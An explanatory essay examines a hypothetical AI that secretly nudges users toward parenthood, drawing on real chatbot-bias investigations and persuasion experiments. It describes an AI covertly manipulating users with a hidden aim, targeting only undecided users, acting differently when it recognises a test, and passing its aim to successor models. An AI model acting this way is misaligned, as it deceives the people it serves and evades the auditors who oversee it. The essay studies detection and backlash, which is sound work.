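# If people discovered that an AI had been secretly steering them to have children: backlash, lost trust, and whether the plan defeats itself

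## What would covert pronatalist steering by an AI be?

Pronatalism is the view that people should have more children, or a policy meant to achieve this. Its supporters vary, as shown by an interview about the second Natal Con, a pronatalist conference of about 200 people, on the website of the Carolina Population Center, a research institute at the University of North Carolina. According to the interview, some attendees wanted a bigger child tax credit, and others described their enemies as the enemies of humanity. Governments also practise pronatalism, mostly with money, through child allowances, parental leave and cheaper childcare.

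Pronatalists watch the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Statisticians calculate it by adding up one year's birth rates for women of each age, so it dips when women merely postpone having children. Where few people die young, a rate of about 2.1, called the replacement level, keeps a population stable, migration aside. It is slightly above two because women bear slightly more boys than girls and some girls die before they can become mothers. Fertility across the developed world is now far below replacement, as Daniel Hess, a pronatalist researcher, writes in the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*.

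If fertility stayed below replacement worldwide for long enough, humanity would end even if nobody died early. In a contented extinction, this happens because satisfied people choose to have too few children, without violence or disaster. Philosophers disagree about whether it would be bad. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that a universal refusal to have children would be about the worst crime imaginable. Jan Narveson, a later utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with it as long as people chose freely.

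A guardian AI, for now hypothetical, is an advanced AI system that treats humanity's survival as part of its task and acts accordingly. Suppose such a system sided with Sidgwick, came to think contented extinction was likely, and began to nudge its users towards parenthood without telling them. That would be covert steering, which means influencing a person's choices while hiding the aim from them.

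### Why a well-meaning system might hide its aim

An AI would not need malice to steer people towards having children. If its task were to keep humanity going, it would have to count extinction through falling births as a failure, just as it would extinction by asteroid. People who saw an asteroid coming would want help, but people drifting contentedly towards extinction live as they like, and each generation has little reason to feel that something has gone wrong. In *Maybe Baby*, Oliver (2026) recounts a conversation with a couple who said they would be happy never to have grandchildren, and he stresses that they meant happy, not resigned. They cited war, pandemics, climate change and the price of housing, so they were more pessimistic than contented, but the prospect of having no descendants did not seem to trouble them.

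The system could openly ask people to have more children, or advise governments to pay them to do so. Fortune (2024) reported the view of two academics, Merchant and Brown, that pronatalist policies have had little effect on birth rates. Their example was Italy's Family Act of 2020, which subsidises childcare, lengthens paternity leave and raises mothers' pay, but did not stop the Italian birth rate from falling. This evidence is thin because it covers one country over four years, the rate might have fallen faster without the Act, and Italy was using money rather than persuasion. The system might expect that a chatbot openly promoting more births would be drawn into a political fight, and that some users would resist because they felt pushed.

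Quiet influence could look more promising. Hess points to research on Brazilian telenovelas, which showed small families and, on his reading, caused birth rates to fall. Perhaps an AI assistant could similarly raise birth rates by making larger families look attractive. It would also have a large audience. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a 2026 Pew survey which found that around half of American adults and 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots, many of them for emotional support.

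So the system tilts its answers slightly, on the grounds that the tilt does each user very little harm, might save the species, and would stop working if explained. But even if open policies do little, it doesn't follow that hidden ones do more, since both might do nothing. The argument also assumes that the problem is urgent, though populations shrink slowly enough to leave time for other methods. And it leaves out the harm from exposure, when users or the public learn of the hidden aim.

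### The running example

Covert pronatalist steering could come from an AI assistant and companion that millions of people ask about tax forms and recipes and also, late at night, about their lives. It is good at both, but when people ask about parenthood, it answers a little more warmly than the facts warrant. It also brings up the regrets of childless people more often than the regrets of parents, without ever explaining why.

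A 34-year-old woman asks the assistant whether she would regret not having a child. It tells her about people in their fifties who wish they had, and adds that the first years are tiring. All of this is true, but an even-handed adviser would also have told her about parents who love their children and would not do it again. She then makes up her own mind, and quite possibly makes the same choice she would have made anyway. Any effect on births would have to come from the small share of users who were close to undecided.

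In this example, the assistant slants its answers deliberately because it has concluded that humanity may dwindle away, and it hides that conclusion from its users and the public. That aim distinguishes its slant from the many that chatbots already have, including some in their advice about pregnancy, which no one has shown to serve a plan. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) put ten personal dilemmas to three leading models for ten countries, and compared the 840 answers with what people in those countries tell the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. All three models leaned towards individualism, more strongly in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles. If that lean affects advice about parenthood at all, it probably favours following your own wishes over giving your parents grandchildren.

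*Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) looked more directly at family size, in texts that language models wrote about South Asian people. The texts praised marriage and stigmatised unmarried people, especially women. The pattern for number of children was faint and inconsistent. In to-do lists written in Indo-Aryan languages, such as Hindi, people without children got a bias score of 0.181 and people with many children 0.179; in Dravidian languages, such as Tamil, those with many children scored slightly higher than those with one or none. These scores measure loaded associations with kinds of people, not advice about having a baby, but they suggest what an unintended slant looks like. If an assistant had merely absorbed some warmth about babies from its training text, its makers could apologise and correct the bias. They would have a harder time explaining an assistant that deliberately favoured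 having children.

### Argument, announced steering and coercion

Covert steering differs from an honest argument for having children. In his essay, Oliver openly tells people who refuse to have children because they think the world is too bleak that they may be mistaken. His readers know what he wants and can take that into account. An AI wouldn't need to be neutral about parenthood either, as long as it let the woman of 34 know that it had a view.

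Covert steering also differs from announced steering, which may work through money, rules or design rather than reasons but has an open aim, as with Italy's Family Act. China is a less clear example. In July 2026, its government introduced rules to curb emotional dependence on chatbots. *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions* (Dupré, 2026) ties the rules to the country's shortage of births. That motive is a headline's interpretation, so the rules are public, but their pronatalist purpose is public only if the interpretation is right. Either way, people who dislike the rules know that they exist and whom to blame.

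Covert steering also differs from coercion. A state that outlaws contraception or fines the childless removes options or penalizes people for choosing them. The assistant does neither, and the woman can still close the app, ask a friend or put the same question to a rival chatbot. Covert steering is much milder than coercion in that respect, but worse in another. People under coercion generally know about it and can resist, evade or vote against it, whereas the woman doesn't know there is anything to resist.

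### What Musk announced, and what Grok did

Elon Musk, who owns the social network X and the AI company xAI, maker of the chatbot Grok, has come closer than anyone else prominent to declaring such a programme. In August 2025 he wrote on X that AI would "one-shot the human limbic system", roughly that it would overwhelm the emotional part of the brain at a stroke, but predicted that it would still raise the birth rate. According to the technology site Futurism, the post ends, "Also, we're gonna program it that way."

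Because Musk said this in public, it counts as announced. But the distinction isn't sharp, because a publicly stated aim can still be hidden from some users. A Grok user who never read the post would know no more about the aim than the woman in the running example. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* describes a similar case involving a different instruction. A line in Grok's published system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot before any conversation starts) told it to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and added, "No need to repeat this to the user." Hardly any user would have known to look the instruction up, even though it was public.

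There is no good evidence that xAI carried out what Musk announced. Futurism found it unclear whether Grok was programmed to raise birth rates. WBUR's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts the most suggestive episode. When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to fix that by morning, and the new answer was low fertility rates. But the first answer dates from 10 July 2025, according to the Latin Times, and the new one appeared by the next morning, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). The change therefore came weeks before Musk announced his plan in August, so it cannot have been xAI carrying out that plan. It also concerned a question about civilization, not about anyone's own life, and Musk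 had publicly complained about the old answer.

The episode does suggest that an owner can quickly and easily tilt a widely used chatbot. The New York Times tested this by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the updates up to 11 July had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, while a version for businesses, without those prompts, stayed much more neutral. The Decoder mentions no question about fertility. Control was also incomplete. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, and the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, quoted in eWeek, observed that it criticises Musk and his positions every day.

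xAI's companion chatbots are the product that Musk himself connected with births. Conger, in *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, reports his claim that they will strengthen people's real-world connections and help against population decline. She also describes how they work. Ani, a flirtatious anime character, and Valentine, her male counterpart, reward users with points for long conversations and for sharing their hopes and dreams. That design encourages people to spend time with a chatbot, which is an odd way to get them to meet each other. Futurism's *If Elon Musk Is So Concerned About Falling Birthrates* argued that such companions would threaten the birth rate, and Hess, who would welcome the opposite, expects the same. xAI did not respond when the Times asked about the chatbots and their safeguards.

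Hess also quotes a post on X by Justine Moore, who wrote that ChatGPT was winning young women over to pronatalism. Moore may have been joking, and the quotation comes with no data. Even if ChatGPT did have this effect, that alone wouldn't show that anyone intended it.

As of December 2026, there is no known case of people discovering that an AI had been secretly steering them to have children. Grok's changed answer is the closest, but it involved neither secrecy nor personal advice. The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, since we wouldn't know about a programme that stayed hidden.

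### Trusting a system and relying on it

The damage from exposure would depend on whether people had relied on the AI or trusted it. People rely on a system when they use it because it works, and they trust it when they believe it means well by them. Someone whose satnav sends her down a flooded road is annoyed, but someone who learns that the friend who recommended her house was taking a commission from the seller feels betrayed, even if the house is good.

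Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he cannot imagine having worked out how to raise a newborn without ChatGPT. *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) uses his remark to show how dependent on chatbots people have become. This seems to be reliance, since a tired parent has a question and the answers help. Vivian, a user whom Conger interviewed, talks to the chatbot Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, and says that she has become happier and more creative since meeting "him". This looks much more like trust, though her affection alone doesn't show that she believes the chatbot has her interests at heart.

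In the running example, the 34-year-old woman relies on the assistant for her tax form and trusts it when she asks about having a child. Suppose she has the child, is glad she did, and then reads in the news that the assistant had been secretly steering people toward having children. Her tax form was correct and the advice turned out well for her. She may keep using the assistant for taxes but never again ask it about her life.

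## Would people find out?

In the running example, the woman learned about the steering from the news. She could hardly have discovered it herself, because she saw only one answer and didn't know what the assistant would have told her without the steering. Someone who collects and compares thousands of answers is much better placed to notice it.

### What one user can notice

Suppose a fair assistant gives encouraging answers to half of all questions about whether to have a child, and a tilted one gives them 55% of the time. A user who asks the tilted assistant ten such questions will typically get five or six encouraging answers. Seven or more might make her suspicious, but while about 27% of the tilted assistant's users would get that many, so would about 17% of the fair one's. Hardly anyone keeps count of such answers, and a user who did would learn very little from them. In an experiment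 described in the next section, few shoppers noticed when an AI promoted products to them.

She could ask a rival chatbot the same question. But if the answers differ, she can't tell which chatbot is biased, or whether either is, since chatbots word their answers differently each time.

Cruder slants are easier to spot. If an assistant links to a campaigning organisation, the user can look the organisation up. If the assistant brings up having children when she asks about her tax form, she will wonder why. A competent guardian AI would presumably avoid both.

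### What an auditor can find

An auditor can ask an AI assistant the same question hundreds of times, which a human adviser wouldn't tolerate. She asks both the suspect assistant and another she has reason to think is fair. Raters who don't know which assistant wrote each answer then mark whether it encourages having children, and she compares the rates for the two assistants.

How many answers she needs depends on the size of the tilt and on how sure she wants to be. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists, and want an 80% chance of catching a real one, which they call the power of the test. On the bell curve, these choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. To tell a rate of 55% from a rate of 50%, the number of answers she needs from each assistant is

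n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 1,560.

The middle bracket measures how much the answers vary by chance, and the last one is the tilt. Because the formula squares the tilt, halving it roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. Detecting a tilt to 60% takes fewer than 400 answers from each assistant, a tilt to 52.5% about 6,260, and a tilt to 51% about 39,200. If the auditor somehow knew that the fair rate was exactly 50%, she wouldn't need the second assistant, and about 780 answers would be enough in the original case.

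A university group or a newspaper could do most of this, since software can send the questions. The auditor would need somewhat more than 1,560, because the formula is meant for independent answers, and answers within one conversation tend to be similar.

Choosing what to compare the assistant with is harder. Nobody knows what share of answers about parenthood should be encouraging, and the 50% here is only an illustration. The auditor can show only that one assistant is more encouraging than another. If all the leading assistants lean the same way, perhaps because they learned from the same texts, comparing them with each other will not reveal that shared leaning. She could instead compare them with their own older versions, or with what parents and childless people tell pollsters about regret, much as the study of ten personal dilemmas compared chatbots with the World Values Survey.

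A system could hide by making the tilt smaller, but then it would achieve less. For a rough calculation with invented numbers, suppose every woman asks the assistant once in her life whether to have a child, and the tilt turns five answers in every hundred from discouraging to encouraging. Suppose also that one in five of the women who get a changed answer has a child because of it, which is generous. That makes one extra child per hundred women, so a total fertility rate of 1.40 would rise to 1.41. To get anywhere near 2.1, a system would have to tilt its answers much harder or return to the subject repeatedly over years of conversation, and either would give auditors more to find.

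The AI would be harder to catch in a random audit if it steered only receptive users. Suppose it picks out the 2% of users who are closest to undecided, gives them encouraging answers 80% of the time, and treats everyone else fairly. Across all users, the rate of encouraging answers rises only from 50% to 50.6%, and an auditor who samples users at random would need about 109,000 answers from each assistant to detect the difference. But if she guesses correctly who the receptive users are and poses as one of them, the difference is 30 points and she needs only 36 answers from each.

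Some AI models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so such a model could give auditors balanced answers while steering everyone else towards having children. Auditors could avoid this problem by analysing conversations donated by real users, but that is slower and raises privacy problems.

### The slants that people have found

The best-documented cases are about abortion, not about whether to have children in general. In April 2025, The Star's *Google's AI Overviews echo anti-abortion messaging, report finds* covered a report on the summaries that Google puts above its search results. Google replied that it designs the summaries to present high-quality information from several perspectives where views differ.

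In November 2025, the American watchdog Campaign for Accountability (2025) published a test of medical advice from AI systems. A medication abortion uses two drugs, one after the other, and some anti-abortion groups promote a treatment that they claim can undo the first. The watchdog describes this "abortion pill reversal" as unproven and potentially dangerous. In late August, its researchers asked ChatGPT, Google AI Mode, Meta AI, Grok and Perplexity whether such a reversal was possible, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025). All five gave out, at least once, the number of a hotline run by the anti-abortion organisation Heartbeat International. The 'Gander (2025), a Michigan news site, reported that 70% of responses suggested the hotline. In half of all responses it was the only number given, according to the watchdog's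 press release, *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* (2025).

These rates are high, but the wording of the questions made high rates likely. Someone who asks about reversing an abortion pill is using the phrase of the hotline's promoters, who have written much of what a search for it turns up. The test shows that chatbots passed on dangerous advice when asked a leading question, but not how they answer a woman who simply says that she is pregnant and unsure.

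Journalists tried something closer to that in 2026. The news site openDemocracy announced their investigation in its newsletter *AI, Abortions and India’s Cockroach Party* (2026), and the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria published the text in Spanish as *Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación*. The journalists invented three people with unplanned pregnancies: a 16-year-old Italian girl, a 28-year-old woman in the probation period of a new job, and an unemployed 38-year-old single mother. As each of them, they questioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in English, German and Italian, typing by hand on different devices in Britain, Germany and Italy. They asked 270 questions in total, about methods, pain, cost, later fertility and other women's experiences, and chose the topics partly from the most common Google searches.

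All four chatbots answered, and all were reassuring. They mixed material from health services and campaigners, often without distinguishing the two. All four drew on or linked to ProFemina, a counselling service that opposes abortion and has ties to Heartbeat International. ChatGPT did so most often, followed by Grok. Gemini gave the journalist posing as the 28-year-old German woman five links to ProFemina, but later in the same conversation warned that such sites often belong to opponents of abortion and select one-sided testimonies to put women off abortion.

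AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decisions, published what appears to be the same investigation. It lists the work among its reporting fellows' stories and describes it as an experiment with four commercial chatbots across Europe. Moore (2026), in *Irish MEPs write to Health Minister as AI chatbots refer women*, gives the main figures. At least one query in four produced a link to an anti-abortion website, and ProFemina appeared in around 17% of responses. In 11 of 12 German conversations, the chatbots suggested the Catholic charity Caritas for counselling. Three invented women each questioning four chatbots would produce exactly 12 German conversations, so it would be a mistake to treat the two publications as independent confirmation.

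The 17% comes to about 46 answers out of 270. If the answers were independent, the margin of error would be four or five points either way, but the true margin is wider because the answers came from only 36 conversations. The sample is still large enough to show that the referrals happen. Small samples suffice because a link to a named website is easy to recognise and a neutral adviser should give few of them. Fewer than 60 answers from each system are enough to tell a rate of 17% from one of 2%. The journalists would have had far more trouble with the running example. With about 67 answers per chatbot, they could have reliably told a fair chatbot from one that gave encouraging answers 73% of the time, but they would probably have missed one that did so 55% of the time.

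They also knew what they were looking for. Mayya Chernobylskaya, a fellow in AlgorithmWatch's *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting Fellowship*, had set out to explore how reactionary groups use AI platforms. Organised campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate watch for bias. Hardly anybody has a similar reason to check whether an assistant is slightly too favourable towards having children, although Musk's announcement may have prompted some people to look.

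### A slant is easier to find than an aim

None of these investigations found that an AI or the company behind it had planned to steer women away from abortion. They traced the slant mostly to the sources that chatbots find online. Amnesty International UK explains how the volume of web content shapes what chatbots tell people about abortion. The newsletter post *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* quotes openDemocracy as explaining that anti-abortion groups have an advantage because they label their web pages well for machines. ProFemina has a large presence. In a submission to the German parliament, its parent organisation 1000plus claimed that the platform had reached more than six million women in five years, and openly described its counselling as pro-life.

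The 'Gander argues that the misinformation did not get into AI systems by accident, and describes how Heartbeat International developed tools that help its affiliates appear at the top of search results. But those groups were trying to reach pregnant women, and the chatbots passed their material on much as a search engine would. The Oxford researcher Chris Russell told the journalists that bias can enter at many points between a model's training and its answer, even when the developer wants it to be neutral.

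This would give a guardian AI some cover, because an auditor who found its answers too warm about parenthood would first suspect the training text or the search results, and she would usually be right. She could test this by switching off web search to see whether the slant remained, or by rewriting the available sources to see whether the answers changed. Finding that the system steered undecided users and left everyone else alone would be much more damaging, because an excess of positive writing about parenthood wouldn't easily explain it. Such targeting would hide the slant best, but if discovered, it would also be among the strongest evidence of intent.

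Opponents of abortion allege that chatbots lean the other way. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative media watchdog, complained that ChatGPT had warned users about crisis pregnancy centres, which counsel women against abortion, and had recommended Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions, as a source of unbiased advice. Students for Life (2026) objected that ChatGPT gives information about obtaining abortion pills even in states that ban them. Oregon Right to Life's *AI Chatbot Directs Kids to Planned Parenthood* made a similar complaint about "Good Rudi", a Grok character for children. Texas Right to Life pointed out that the abortion-rights group Plan C's own annual report describes how the group works to improve the answers that AI platforms give.

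Both sides can be right about their examples. Chatbots send people to abortion providers, and they also sent the journalists to ProFemina. Women on Web's *We're Launching A-Line to Keep Abortion Online* reports 431 clicks from ChatGPT to the group's site in 2024 and 8,623 in 2025. But each side tends to ask questions that produce the answers it objects to, so their examples can't show which way a chatbot leans on average. The journalists' test is better evidence than most of the complaints because it used a fixed set of questions in several languages and drew on common searches. However, its headline figures count referrals to only one side.

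### What followed

Politicians responded to the 2026 investigation within weeks. In September, Lynn Boylan and Kathleen Funchion, two Irish members of the European Parliament (MEPs), wrote to Ireland's health minister. They asked the government to test the advice chatbots give in Ireland, because the journalists had not done so, and especially to check whether chatbots direct women to My Options, the official service for unplanned pregnancies. Moore adds that their party, Sinn Féin, planned to raise the matter in the Irish parliament.

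*68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (InfoVaticana, 2026) reports that 68 MEPs questioned the European Commission in October about chatbots that recommend pro-life resources. ADF, a Christian legal advocacy group, called the move censorship. Its complaint suggests how a dispute over pronatalist advice might go. Critics would want the slant removed, and sympathisers would say a legitimate view was being suppressed. But abortion is more polarised than parenthood, and nobody in this dispute has shown that an AI hid an aim. If an AI were confirmed to have deceived people, fewer people might defend it.

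The 'Gander reported that Michigan lawmakers were trying to counter abortion misinformation from chatbots. If/When/How, a US legal-help organisation, tells people not to use AI for abortion information and to go directly to specialists instead.

Whether people took such advice is unclear. There seem to be no public figures on whether use of any chatbot fell after one of these exposures. The Women on Web clicks rose twentyfold, but they predate the July investigation. Salon's *AI's abortion misinformation problem* (2026), published a month after the investigation, mentions an abortion-information site whose referrals from AI assistants had risen over two years. With use growing that fast, a few thousand people could have stopped asking chatbots about pregnancy without noticeably changing the totals. Most users probably never heard of the investigation. Total usage also wouldn't show whether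 someone had stopped confiding in an assistant but still used it for her taxes.

### When instructions leak

People have also exposed slants by finding the instructions behind them, which is much better evidence of intent. On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X, including one about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Users noticed immediately because the remarks were irrelevant. xAI soon said that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic, but did not name the person. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its checks on changes, and set up a team to monitor the answers around the clock.

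The person who made that change was very clumsy. If Grok had inserted the same opinion only into conversations about South Africa, the change might have lasted for months. Still, the incident shows that a company under pressure may publish some of its instructions. Outsiders later found the line about media bias by reading the published prompts.

In August 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several of its characters. These included a "crazy conspiracist" instructed to hold wild conspiracy theories and Ani, a companion from the product line that Musk had connected with births. None of the prompt text quoted in the press concerned having children. This is mild evidence that the companions had no pronatalist instruction at that time, but a company can also shape a model's behavior through training, which would not show up in an exposed prompt.

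Meta's rules for its chatbot's conversations with users under 18 came out through a leak. In February 2026, KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* summarised a Mother Jones investigation into the rules. According to the leaked documents, they forbid the chatbot to give minors advice about sexual health or information that would help them get an abortion. Meta disputed the claims. A tester might have noticed that the chatbot avoided these subjects, but would have had to guess whether Meta had ordered this or an overcautious filter had caused it.

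The aims of some chatbots can be found in their marketing, without any leak. Choose Life Marketing, a company that serves anti-abortion pregnancy centres, built a chatbot named Olive. Reproaction, which opposes such centres, quotes the company's website as offering guidance to "abortion minded women searching for answers". But a frightened woman who opens a chat window on a pregnancy centre's site may well not have read that marketing.

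All of these aims came from people, who had written most of them down. A guardian AI that reached its own conclusion about contented extinction would not need a line in a prompt or a memo to staff.

### How long a secret can last

A single audit may miss the steering, but the steering has to escape every later one as well. The simplest way to think about this is to assume the same chance of exposure every year. If that chance is h, the chance that the secret survives T years is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times, so the chance of exposure by then is

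1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

If the risk of exposure is 1% a year, the chance that people find out is 26% over 30 years and 63% over a century. At 5% a year, the chance is 79% over 30 years. To have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for a century, the system would have to hold the yearly risk to about one in 950.

A century may not be long enough. With a total fertility rate of 1.4 and low mortality, each generation is about two-thirds the size of the one before. Ten generations, or roughly 300 years, would reduce a population of eight billion to about 140 million, still far from extinction. If the system had to keep steering that long, a 1% yearly risk of exposure would compound to a 95% chance.

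The yearly risk of discovery won't be constant. New auditing methods would raise it, and so would old records. Users keep screenshots and exported conversations, so a researcher in 2050 could test answers from 2030 with tools nobody has today. But interest may fade after several audits find nothing, which would lower the risk.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also makes exposure less likely over the long run. Suppose the chance of exposure is either 2% a year or zero, and both are equally likely. The average is still 1%, but the chance of exposure within a century is about 43%, compared with 63% if the risk were known to be 1% a year, because half of the time the programme can never be exposed. The longer a programme stays hidden, the more likely it is to be one that nobody can detect.

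### Grimes's model, and an AI with nobody to talk

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes modelled how likely a secret is to get out. He assumed that everyone who knows the secret has the same small chance p of revealing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. If N people know, the chance that at least one of them reveals it in a year is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the risk accumulates over time. He estimated p from three secrets that had come out: the American surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated; and a scandal over unsound forensic evidence at the FBI. He used the estimate most favourable to the conspirators, which was about four in a million.

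On that figure, a secret known to about 2,500 people has about a 5% chance of being exposed within five years, and one known to about 125 people has the same chance within a century. For 2,500 people, that is about 1% a year, the rate used above. Grimes wanted to show that a faked moon landing, which he thought would have involved some 411,000 people, would have come out within about four years. But his model also implies that if 50 employees of an AI company knew about the steering, the chance that one of them would reveal it within a century would be only 2%.

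That seems far too low, and critics have found several weaknesses in the model. It uses only secrets that came out, which probably makes secrets look more likely to leak than they are. Grimes's head counts have the opposite effect. For the surveillance programme he used roughly the entire staff of the National Security Agency, 30,000 people, most of whom presumably knew nothing about it. If far fewer people knew, each of them was far more likely to talk than his figure implies. The Tuskegee doctors had published articles about their study in medical journals, so it is doubtful that the study was a secret in the relevant sense. Critics also noticed that some of his curves showed the chance of exposure falling as conspirators died, although the chance that a secret has already come out can't fall over time. The model's numbers deserve little weight, but its general point that the risk rises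 with the number of people who know is useful.

An AI might be able to carry out the plan without any person knowing about it. If the assistant in the running example reached its conclusion alone and told no one, N, the number of people who know the secret, would be zero, and so would the chance of a leak under Grimes's formula. No employee would feel guilty or talk to a reporter. This is the best reason to think that an AI could keep such a secret longer than any government has.

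But the formula counts only people who talk, and an AI faces scrutiny that human conspirators seldom do. Strangers can question it millions of times a day, and it can't refuse them all without becoming useless. In the openDemocracy investigation, a journalist asked ChatGPT whether it had read ProFemina's website. It replied that it had, that the site aims to make people reconsider abortion, and that it should have explained this better. This is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, since chatbots readily produce apologies that fit the question. A system hiding its aims would also be more careful, but it would have to be careful in every conversation, and users could compare its answers.

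Developers can also examine a model's internal workings, and they replace their models often. A new model would not automatically share the old one's aim. The old model could try to pass its aim on through the data or code used to build its successor, but that would leave traces for engineers to find. Each new model might instead reach the same conclusion independently. Researchers could observe this by giving a test model the task of protecting humanity and seeing what it does when people ask about children.

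These methods don't give a yearly chance of discovery, and nobody has enough cases to estimate one. They do suggest that a researcher working through old conversations might uncover the steering only when the children it helped bring about are old enough to read the results.

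## How do people react when they learn that an AI steered them?

By the time a researcher found the steering in old conversations, the woman in the running example might have a child at school. She might turn against the assistant, regret her decision, or not mind. No one has studied people in her position, but researchers have run several experiments in which they told people afterward that an AI had secretly steered them. Outside the laboratory, people have discovered hidden AI persuasion on Reddit, and users have lost AI companions they loved.

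### Reactance and persuasion knowledge

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that when people feel someone is threatening a freedom they believe they have, they get an urge to reassert it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what was wanted. He called this urge reactance. It grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat, and it can show up as anger, a new liking for the discouraged option, or hostility towards whoever made the threat. Few freedoms matter more to people than choosing whether to have a child, so on Brehm's theory, people who discovered that an AI had secretly steered that choice should feel strong reactance.

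People can react to a threat to their freedom only once they notice it, and covert steering is hidden from them. By the time they find out, they have often already made the choice. Someone steered into buying a book can return it, but a mother can't undo having a child, so she can direct her reactance only at the assistant or at choices she has yet to make.

The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright offered a different account in 1994, the persuasion knowledge model. People learn over their lives how persuasion works, who attempts it and why, and they use this knowledge to cope with it. When they realise that something they took for ordinary conversation was a tactic, they reinterpret it and change their view of whoever used it. When the assistant told the woman about people in their fifties who wished they had had children, she took it as information. After the news, she would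 remember it as a sales technique and might wonder whether the assistant's friendliness had been one too.

The same person could have both reactions. Reactance would probably make her angry and turn her against whatever the AI was promoting. If she responds with persuasion knowledge, she would probably be calmer, discounting the advice and thinking less of the adviser but keeping her choice if she has other reasons for it.

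### Shoppers who learned afterwards

Researchers who deceive participants normally tell them the truth afterward in a debriefing, so participants learn of the deception on a small scale. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured what people did after a debriefing. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, one-fifth of which the software had randomly marked as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would produce. Others talked to a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, and 61.2% chose one.

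Few participants noticed that the chatbot was promoting sponsored books. The researchers asked them which books, if any, the system had favoured. On average, 17.9% of the books that people named were sponsored, counting those who had noticed nothing as zero. When the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent, the figure fell to 9.5%. That instruction also made the chatbot less persuasive, because it used less praise and fewer personal appeals, and only 40.7% of the people who used it chose a sponsored book.

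Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Next, they learned which books the system had been promoting and could choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in every group that a chatbot had tried to persuade, although Salvi and colleagues had predicted that people would stick to their decisions. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be chance.

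Only 30% to 39% of participants had kept their book, so a drop of five points means that roughly one in seven of them gave it up. That average includes people who had resisted the chatbot and chosen an unsponsored book. If none of those people changed their minds, and if the people the chatbot had steered were as likely as the rest to have kept their books, then about a quarter of the steered people who had kept their books gave them up. Even then, most people who had wanted the book still wanted it after learning how they had come to choose it.

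Salvi and colleagues interpret the fall as reactance, but two of their other results make that less certain. A chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally produced a fall of 3.2 points, so active persuasion may account for only a small part of the effect. Participants who had seen a warning and "Sponsored" labels throughout also gave up their books just as often as those who had seen neither, although they had much less to discover. The researchers suspect that the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation, told people more than the labels had. If so, the reaction to an exposed guardian AI would depend partly on how people heard about it. A headline about women tricked into motherhood would probably do more damage than a table of answer rates, even if both described the same steering.

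Shoppers also had trouble knowing what to correct for. The chatbots' success in steering them to sponsored books was associated more with caveats about the other books and flat descriptions of them than with praise for the sponsored ones. A shopper who discovers this can discount the praise, but she still doesn't know what a fair description of the other books would have included. Likewise, the woman could discount what the assistant told her about regret, but she would have to look elsewhere for the views of the parents it left out.

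### Telling people sooner

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, warned some participants while a chatbot was still steering them. The 488 American participants asked the chatbot for everyday advice, such as how to manage money. It had secret instructions to push them towards a harmful conclusion, such as taking large financial risks. After the chatbot's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, the screen tagged the chatbot's tactics, and these participants could click to see an explanation and the hidden aim behind them.

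Participants rated a statement of the harmful conclusion from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without the tags moved 15.3 points towards it, and those with the tags moved 3.3 points, 78% less. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the chatbot had good intentions averaged 3.51 with the tags and 5.02 without. Participants with the tags also rated it as much less ethical and reliable, and less capable by a smaller margin.

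At the end of the study, Smith and colleagues told participants what the chatbot had been trying to do. They then repeated four questions about AI assistants in general that participants had answered at the start, and trust had fallen in both groups. This looks like spillover, in which distrust of a deceptive system spreads to systems that did not deceive. But every participant had talked to a manipulative chatbot, so there was no comparison group that talked to an honest one. Spending half an hour on a survey about AI advice might itself lower trust a little. The researchers also did not check whether the distrust lasted until the next day.

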